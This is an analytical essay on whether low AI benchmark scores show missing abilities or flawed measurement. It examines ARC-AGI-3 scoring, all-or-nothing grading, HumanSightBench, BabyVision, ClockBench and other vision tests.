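The results for OpenClaw, the weakest system, are the best test of momom2's charge. It finished at least one level in 19 games and never more than two. In 17 of these games, its score is exactly the maximum for the levels it finished, so it played those levels at about human pace or better. With the maximum in all 19, it would have scored 5.3 percent overall instead of 5.2, so squaring lowered its score by about a tenth of a percentage point. Its score is low because it got stuck early and early levels carry little weight.

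In this comparison, squaring mostly separates systems that can already finish games, which is nearly the opposite of the charge against it. OPINE-World finished 20 games but scored 100 percent on only 12, so it lost points for inefficiency on the other eight.

OpenClaw is only one system, though, and if its runs had a limit on actions, any level it would have finished after that limit counts as unfinished. Level counts for the four launch models would be better evidence, but ARC Prize's published score table doesn't include them.

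The larger distortion is in the human figure. People get 100 percent by definition, but a person who finished every level with one and a half times the baseline number of actions would score 44 percent. OpenAI estimates the average tester's score on the public games at 48 percent, which accounts for both this penalty and unfinished levels. The rule makes models look further behind people when models lose points for extra actions but the human score is not reduced in the same way.

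### Astra's action efficiency

With the provider-memory harness and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected models to keep using more actions than people even after they learned to finish the games.

ARC Prize also observed a "binary-like pattern". Once a frontier model works out how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person, though brute-force programs still need far more actions. OpenClaw's results fit this pattern too. If most models either work out a game or get stuck, squaring can't change their scores much, because it doesn't affect levels played at human pace or left unfinished. The pattern would also make scores rise steeply under any rule, since a model that works out a new kind of game gains several levels at once.

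This evidence is limited because a plot of efficiency on finished levels, like the one ARC Prize published, leaves out any level on which a model was making slow progress when it ran out of actions. Also, Astra's 96 percent comes from a run in which the model scored 98.6 percent overall, so it is poor evidence of how weaker models fail.

Nobody told the people or Astra to save moves, but Astra could reason for a long time before each move without lowering its score. Its result shows that it needed less experience of the games than the median person who finished each level, but not that it needed less effort.

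RHAE can't measure how far a model is ahead of people, either. A model that used half the baseline number of actions would have a squared ratio of 4, which the cap reduces to 1.15. *Tycho* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both scored 100 percent on the public games with the Tycho harness, although GPT-5.6 Sol took 7,766 actions and Claude Opus 5 took 6,641. momom2 is right to complain that the score hides superhuman performance, but that matters little for a test of whether models have caught up.

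### All-or-nothing scoring of long tasks

ARC-AGI-3 gives some credit for unfinished games. Many other tests give none, so small error rates compound, as when a model has to get every cell of a large ARC grid right. If a task has n steps and the model gets each one right with independent probability p, its chance of success is pⁿ.

| Reliability per step | Success on 50 steps | Success on 200 steps |
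|---|---|---|
| 95% | 8% | Below 0.01% |
| 98% | 36% | 2% |
| 99% | 61% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 95% | 82% |

A person who gets 99.9 percent of steps right and a model that gets 98 percent right differ by less than two points when each step is scored separately. The same difference in reliability produces a 59-point gap on a 50-step task that counts as correct only if every step is right.

The calculation assumes that nobody corrects errors, which is often false. If the model notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective reliability per step rises from 98 to 99.8 percent, and its success rate on 50-step tasks rises from 36 to 90 percent. A low score on a long task may therefore come from poor checking as much as from errors in individual steps.

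The errors also may not be independent. A model that completely misunderstands 64 percent of tasks and does the rest perfectly also scores 36 percent. Making it more careful at each step would hardly raise its score.

### The debate about sudden jumps

Some abilities, such as adding long numbers, seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from the scoring. If an answer has five digits and all must be right, a model that improves from 50 to 70 to 90 percent accuracy per digit goes from 3 to 17 to 59 percent on whole answers. When the researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the models' improvement looked much smoother.

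Jason Wei, who had helped popularise the idea of sudden abilities, replied in a 2023 blog post that for many tasks only the exact answer is useful. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 isn't much better than any other wrong number. Wei was disputing the conclusion that the jump is unimportant, not the calculation.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) found that on some tasks, models scored no better than guessing until they could predict text well enough, and then improved, even with smoother measures. So changing the scoring rule makes some jumps disappear, but not all of them. These studies compared models of different sizes on short questions, so they don't show which kind of jump happened on ARC-AGI-3. The completion data and the bound on squaring are more direct evidence on that question.

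### When partial success is useful

MazeBench, a three-dimensional maze game with 256 rooms and 100 gems to collect, shows how much partial credit can matter. In a 36-hour run described in *Schema*, GPT-6 Astra with the Schema harness collected 33 gems. The median among the 50 best human players on the leaderboard was 29. If only collecting all 100 gems counted, Astra and the median player would both score zero, which would hide how similar their results were. DiG-bench, a set of 70 text games, counts only complete wins. Claude Opus 5 won 71.4 percent of the games, but that score doesn't show whether it lost the others on the first level or the last.

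Partial credit is appropriate when an unfinished task still has value. A collection of 33 gems has some value, and so does a report with 49 correct figures and one wrong one, if a reader can easily spot the mistake. But if a 50-step task ends in a bank transfer to the wrong account, the 49 correct steps are worth nothing, and the all-or-nothing score is the informative one.

If every action takes the same time or money, a model that needs twice as many actions as a person uses twice as much, and the plain ratio describes that better than the squared one. The squared penalty makes more sense if extra actions become increasingly harmful, as when each one risks damaging a machine.

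All-or-nothing scores are also worth taking seriously because errors can be hard to find. If a model makes one mistake in 50 steps and nobody knows where, someone has to check all 50, so a model that gets 98 percent of steps right may save much less work than that figure suggests.

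## Tests that separate the two readings, applied to benchmarks still unsolved

A benchmark score comes from one combination of tasks, presentation, harness and scoring rule. To find out whether a low score reflects a missing ability, researchers have to change part of that combination and rerun the test. They should change one thing at a time, because if a model gets both a clearer picture and more time to reason, nobody can tell which change raised its score. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) uses "internal validity" to mean how far a result can be attributed to the factor under study, and treats it as a precondition of construct validity.

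### Eight changes and what each reading predicts

| Change | If models lack the ability | If the measurement is at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Present the same task in another form | The score barely rises | The score rises a lot |
| Give the model the memory or tools that people had | The score barely rises | The score rises a lot |
| Give partial credit | The model still earns little | Many answers turn out to be nearly right |
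| Put people under the model's conditions | People still succeed | People start to fail too |
| Repeat the runs | The same questions fail | Different questions fail each time |
| Compare models from different companies | Most of them fail the same questions | Mainly the models used to select the questions fail |
| Write fresh tasks for the same skill | The model fails those too | The model does much better |
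| Compare scores with practical work | Low scorers fail at jobs that need the skill | The score predicts little |

Few results will match one column exactly, so the size of the change matters. If people score 90 percent and a new presentation raises a model's score from 40 to 60 percent, the change has closed 20 points of the 50-point gap. People should take the new version too, since it may be easier for everyone.

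A new presentation or harness can also help too much by giving away part of the solution. The picture descriptions in Wang and colleagues' two-stage experiment may have done this, and some ARC-AGI-3 harnesses contained their designers' own ideas about how to play.

Each change detects only some faults. A rerun exposes bad luck but not a wrong answer key. Comparing models from several companies exposes a weakness found in only one of them, but not a problem they all face, such as software that shrinks every image. Researchers could check for that problem by showing people the same shrunken images and seeing whether they still answer correctly.

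It is sometimes easier to test directly for the skills or knowledge that a question requires but is not meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) advises designers to test the required answer format separately and allow retries, and to check any background knowledge that a question needs. On a picture test, for example, designers could ask the model to read the labels before asking the real question.

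New tasks help establish which ability a model lacks. Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who helped organise the workshop described by Stanford HAI, wants AI researchers to infer a trait from the pattern of results across many tasks, as psychologists do. For example, a model that gets lost in mazes but can follow a tangled wire probably isn't generally unable to track lines.

The comparison with practical work mainly shows whether a low score matters. It is only indirect evidence of what caused the score.

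### How far one result should move a reader

Suppose models fail a set of picture questions that people can answer. A reader considers three explanations, and then someone reruns the test.

| Explanation | Starting probability | Chance that the failures persist |
|---|---|---|
| The models lack the ability | 50% | 90% |
| The software shrinks the images too much | 25% | 90% |
| The designers kept questions that models had missed by luck | 25% | 30% |

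If the failures persist, the probability that the models lack the ability is

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3) = 60 percent.

For a reader who starts at 50 percent, a persistent failure should raise the estimated probability of a missing capability only to 60 percent, while a failure that disappears should lower it to 20 percent.

Now suppose the failures also persist with another company's model and with fresh questions, and that the same likelihoods apply. A reader who treats the three results as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 1.5 three times and arrives at 77 percent. But the software shrank the images in all three tests, so none of them counts against that explanation. The correct figure is

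0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.25 × 0.9³ + 0.25 × 0.3³) ≈ 66 percent.

More tests of this kind could never raise it above 67 percent, because a missing ability and shrunken images predict the same results.

A single test with full-size images is more informative than all of these. Suppose the failures have a 90 percent chance of persisting if the ability is missing, 20 percent if the images caused them and 30 percent if they were due to luck. If they persist, the probability that the ability is missing rises from 66 to about 90 percent, and if they disappear, it falls to about 20 percent.

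### How HumanSightBench chooses its questions

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) is a large test of everyday vision. The team, most of whom work or interned at ByteDance's AI group Seed, was careful but did only part of the work needed to separate the two readings. They collected 2,876 questions, each with one image and a short answer. The questions include how many eggs three trays can hold and which way a cartoon fox is looking.

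Each question had to be clear, have one correct answer visible in the image, and be impossible to guess without the image. Three adults also had to give the official answer independently, each within 60 seconds. They could zoom in on the image but not edit it. After these checks, the researchers removed questions that models found too easy. They don't report which models they used, where they set the threshold or how many questions they removed, so the selection may have put some of the tested models at a disadvantage.

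The paper reports no overall human score. The three reviewers would score close to 100 percent on the remaining questions, but only because their answers decided which questions remained. Suppose people have a 95 percent chance of correctly answering each question in half of the candidate set and a 70 percent chance for each of the rest. All three reviewers would be right on the same 86 percent of the easier questions and 34 percent of the harder ones, and a new person would average about 88 percent on the questions that remained. This selection rule is much stricter than the two-in-ten rule for ARC-AGI-3, but it doesn't measure how well people do either.

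The model scores are also generous because they use pass@3, which counts a question as solved if the model gets it right at least once in three tries. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6 percent could therefore correspond to an average accuracy on a single try anywhere between 22 and 66 percent.

### Scores on the 21 abilities

Astra had the highest overall score of the eight models, followed by Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max with 63.9 percent and ByteDance's Seed-Evolving with 58.4. The others were GLM-5.3-Flash (46.2), Kimi K2.6 (42.2), GPT-5.6 Sol (37.2), Qwen3VL-235B-Thinking (32.4) and GLM-4.6V (24.0). The eight included no Google or Anthropic model.

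| Ability | Questions | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract concepts | 33 | 48.5% | 63.6% |
| Counting | 131 | 27.5% | 26.0% |
| Basic recognition (by meaning) | 10 | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| Actions and interactions | 10 | 60.0% | 90.0% |
| States and attributes | 15 | 60.0% | 66.7% |
| Colours | 156 | 65.4% | 69.2% |
| Relations in meaning | 10 | 80.0% | 60.0% |
| Basic recognition (fine detail) | 100 | 76.0% | 61.0% |
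| Grids | 81 | 92.6% | 75.3% |
| Line tracing | 25 | 84.0% | 80.0% |
| Contours | 61 | 68.9% | 54.1% |
| Visual reasoning | 32 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Orientation and viewpoint | 108 | 56.5% | 56.5% |
| Mirror images | 64 | 79.7% | 78.1% |
| Locating and understanding text | 327 | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Text layout | 70 | 81.4% | 84.3% |
| Text content | 137 | 45.3% | 42.3% |
| Characters | 484 | 53.9% | 66.9% |
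| Less common languages | 300 | 58.3% | 60.7% |
| Shapes | 247 | 89.9% | 84.2% |
| Charts | 475 | 78.7% | 67.4% |

In the groups with only ten questions, one more correct answer adds ten points. Astra's lead over Seed-Evolving in counting is only two questions. The overall score mostly reflects reading text, shapes and charts, which make up 71 percent of the benchmark, though Astra still comes first when all 21 abilities are weighted equally.

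Counting is clearly the weakest ability, with every model scoring between 4.6 and 27.5 percent. In most other groups, Astra did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's earlier model, which means many of the failures were temporary. Both models received the images at their original size.

### The 461 questions that eight models failed

Before what Su and colleagues call "the GPT-6-Astra update", all eight models had failed 461 of the 2,876 questions in all three runs. Su and colleagues don't give an updated count. They also quote Astra's answers to questions from that earlier stage, so the update may have replaced earlier Astra results rather than added a new model.

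Su and colleagues argue that shared failures are stronger evidence of a common limitation than errors by a single model. The overlap is certainly too large to be chance. If the eight models in the final results had failed independently, the expected share of questions that none of them solved would be the product of their failure rates,

0.63 × 0.34 × 0.54 × 0.42 × 0.36 × 0.76 × 0.58 × 0.68 ≈ 0.5 percent,

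or about 15 questions. Leaving Astra out gives about 43, still far fewer than 461.

But failures overlap whenever some questions are harder for models than others. The cause could be a lack of ability, a wrong answer key, or a change to the images before the models process them.

Three people independently agreed on nearly every answer, so the share of wrong answer keys should be small. It could still be larger among the 461, as happens with adversarial selection. One published example is also hard to reconcile with the one-minute limit. It asks how many rings in an image have exactly the same colour as a marked ring, and the official answer is 106. To finish in time, each of the three people would have had to find and count nearly two matching rings a second without an error.

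A wrong answer key can't explain why the models failed that question, though. Four models gave twelve answers, ranging from 16 to 171, and the only repeated number was 150, which appeared twice. At least ten of the answers were therefore wrong, whatever the correct count is. The question probably does reveal a weakness in counting, but it is doubtful that people find it easy.

In another example, a speech bubble contains the letters "cirto", according to the answer key, but all twelve model answers were "Grito", the Spanish word for a shout. Su and colleagues think the models gave a likely word instead of the letters on the page. The key is also worth checking when every model gives the same "wrong" answer. Printing a few dozen made-up words in the same lettering would be an easy way to test the researchers' explanation.

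Automated grading could also produce shared failures. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared each answer with the key, and the researchers report no manual check of its decisions. If it wrongly rejects correct answers phrased a certain way, it may do so for every model.

The way models receive images is harder to rule out as a cause. Su and colleagues resized the images for only three of the eight models in the final results, so their resizing can't explain failures that all eight share. But a company's own software may shrink or divide an image before the model processes it. The reviewers could also zoom in, while each model received the image once. Letting a model request enlarged sections of the image would show how much this matters.

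Luck and the quirks of one model are therefore poor explanations for the shared failures, but these failures don't establish that the models lack an ability. The researchers acknowledge that their checks don't isolate perception as the cause of an error. The case for a common limitation is strongest in counting, where all the models failed on the same 62 percent of the questions. Even there, partial credit would help, since the scoring treats a count off by one the same as a count off by 90.

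About two-thirds of the 461 failures lie outside counting and the three other abilities with separately reported rates, so counting can't explain most of them. The easiest next step would be to give all 461 questions to new people, which would take each person less than eight hours at a minute per question. If they scored 95 percent, bad questions would no longer be a serious explanation. If they scored 60 percent, much of the models' supposed limitation would be in doubt.

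### BabyVision and KidVis

*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) offers a better human comparison. Its 388 questions are of the kind found in books for children under 12, such as mazes, tangled lines and stacks of blocks. Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and averaged 94.1 percent. In January 2026, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, averaged 49.7 percent over three runs, and GPT-5.2 averaged 34.4 percent.

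Children aged 3, 6, 10 and 12 took a 20-question version. Most models did worse than the average three-year-old, and Gemini was about 20 points behind the six-year-olds. But each question was worth five points, and all the children came from one school population.

The results for each type of puzzle are more informative than the total. On one type of line puzzle, Gemini scored 83.3 percent and GPT-5.2 scored 55.6, while most other models scored close to zero. Gemini's success shows that a model can answer these questions in that format, so the other models' failures probably reflect a real weakness. In counting stacked blocks, people scored 100 percent and no model scored above 20.5.

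Chen and colleagues believe that models lose visual detail because they turn pictures into words. To get around this, they asked three image-generating models to draw their answers to 280 of the questions. The best of the three, NanoBanana-Pro, scored 18.3 percent, and none of them solved a maze. These results are inconclusive because different models gave the written and drawn answers, and drawing a path neatly is a separate skill. A test that changed only the answer format would have the same model answer the same questions in both ways.

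Gemini's 49.7 percent is also too old to be strong evidence about current models. Astra scored 84 percent on line tracing in HumanSightBench, which suggests that at least one of the weaknesses has shrunk, though the questions are different and Astra had three tries.

A second test from the same month shows how much the gap depends on the choice of tasks. *KidVis* (2026) is also presented as a test of child-level vision, but on it GPT-5 scored 67.3 percent, 28 points below people's 95.3 percent. GPT-5.2, a later model from the same series, was 60 points behind people on BabyVision. Models scored below people on both benchmarks, but neither gap measures child-level vision in general.

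### ClockBench

When ClockBench came out, people read its analog clocks correctly 89.1 percent of the time, and the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 13.3 percent, according to The Decoder. *AI models can correctly read analogue clocks only 50% of time* (Agarwal, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 High had the best score in April 2026, about 50 percent.

ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark* describes a task in which a model must decide whether a clock shows a possible time, then report the hours, minutes and anything else on the dial in JSON. It must also answer questions that involve adding time, rotating a hand or converting New York time to another time zone. A model could fail some of these steps even if it reads the hands perfectly.

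Closely related models also got very different scores. The Instruct version of Qwen 3-VL scored 39.4 percent and the Thinking version 14.4, while GPT-5 Chat scored 32.8 and GPT-5 High 11.1. In both cases, the version built to reason at length did worse. The versions in each pair differ in training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of reasoning, but they show that a low score from one version is weak evidence about the whole family's visual ability.

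GPT-4o scored 54.8 percent on an older test of clocks and gauges, far above the best score on ClockBench at its launch. The Decoder concludes that ClockBench is much harder. Any claim about whether models can read clocks therefore has to specify the kind of clock.

*How AIs Fail at Reading Clocks* comes closest to a proper one-change test. Models read a dial almost perfectly when the tip of the pointer reached the labels, but their accuracy collapsed when it was too short to reach them. This would explain why they have more trouble with the hour hand than with the minute hand. If so, the models can read the numbers and understand the dial but can't extend a line in the right direction. This is a capability gap, but a much narrower one than an inability to tell the time.

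### The furniture manual and ZeroBench

The top models scored about 40 percent on Epoch AI's IKEA furniture test, but people have tried it only informally, so there is no strong human baseline. The author thinks the test plausibly measures something of wider importance, but it uses only one manual, so we can't tell whether the models would do as badly on another. They could have scored low because they misread the labels, overlooked small screws or failed to match a photograph to a drawing, and separate questions could easily test each of these.

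There is even less evidence about ZeroBench, a set of difficult questions about images. AnotherWrapper's *Zerobench Main Pass At 5* (2026) lists one model in October 2026, Kimi K3, which solved 23 percent of the questions at least once in five tries, so its average accuracy could be anything from 4.6 to 23 percent. The listing doesn't specify whether the model used tools. It also gives no human score, so it can't show whether people find ZeroBench easy.

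New benchmarks can also look harder than they are. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet.

| Benchmark | Tests with results so far | Most useful missing test |
|---|---|---|
| HumanSightBench | Repeated runs, several model families | New people on the 461 shared failures |
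| BabyVision | Repeated runs, several model families, drawn answers from different models | The same model answering in words and drawings |
| ClockBench | Several model families, pointer length (a separate study) | Answers in plain language instead of JSON |
| Furniture manual | Several top models on one manual | A human score and more manuals |
| ZeroBench | Five tries by Kimi K3 | A human score |

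### How often benchmarks justify their claims

Such omissions are common. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4 percent of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measures what it is supposed to measure, and even that figure includes papers whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better. About a third (32.4 percent) compared models with people, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty.

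Most papers defined the ability their benchmark was meant to test, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Reviewers' agreement on how to classify papers was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies and other groups publish without peer review, so it doesn't show how the best-known benchmarks that people solve easily compare.

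HumanSightBench does better than most by this standard, since it explains what it measures and checks every question with people. But it gives no margins of error. With 131 counting questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for Astra's score of 27.5 percent runs from about 20 to 35 percent.

### Do these failures matter in practice?

Common-sense slips matter little, according to Epoch AI's newsletter, but that view depends on models noticing their mistakes later in a task. The author also finds such slips increasingly hard to find, and thinks tests like SimpleBench will mainly be useful for countering claims that AI is infallible.

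Researchers who studied how AI models read clocks feared that similar subtle errors could have severe consequences in medical imaging or self-driving cars (IEEE Spectrum, 2025). One of them, Conde, said that "we cannot take model performance for granted". The concern is reasonable, but a failure to read a clock isn't evidence that a model trained on medical scans will misread a scan.

A model can notice its mistake if something later in the task contradicts it, as the missing car does at the car wash. But if it counts 78 rings instead of 106, or silently corrects a misspelt name while copying a document, nothing may ever reveal the error. Asking again doesn't always help either. Four models said the cartoon fox was looking at the viewer in all twelve answers, though it was looking to the left. Epoch AI's argument, which was about trick questions in text, is therefore plausible for those questions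 but much weaker for mistakes in perception.

Some evidence suggests that visual errors affect professional work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page includes a test of specialised charts, such as survival curves and contour maps, on which Gemini 4 Argon scored 71.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra scored 71 percent. But the questions also require expert knowledge, so the lost points may have little to do with perception.

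To settle the question, researchers would have to check whether a benchmark predicts failures at work. Ho and colleagues made a related comparison, between benchmark scores and METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model fails half the time. For the 18 benchmarks with enough data, a typical benchmark's scores explained about 62 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon (median R² = 0.62). Some benchmarks did much worse, and predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were less accurate than guessing the average time horizon.

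Even a high R² wouldn't show that the particular skill matters, since newer models do better at almost everything. A more convincing study would test whether, among models of similar overall ability, those that are worse at counting in HumanSightBench also make more mistakes in a practical task such as a warehouse inventory. Until someone does this, a company that wants a model to count stock would learn more from testing it several times on a hundred photographs of its own shelves than from any of these benchmarks.
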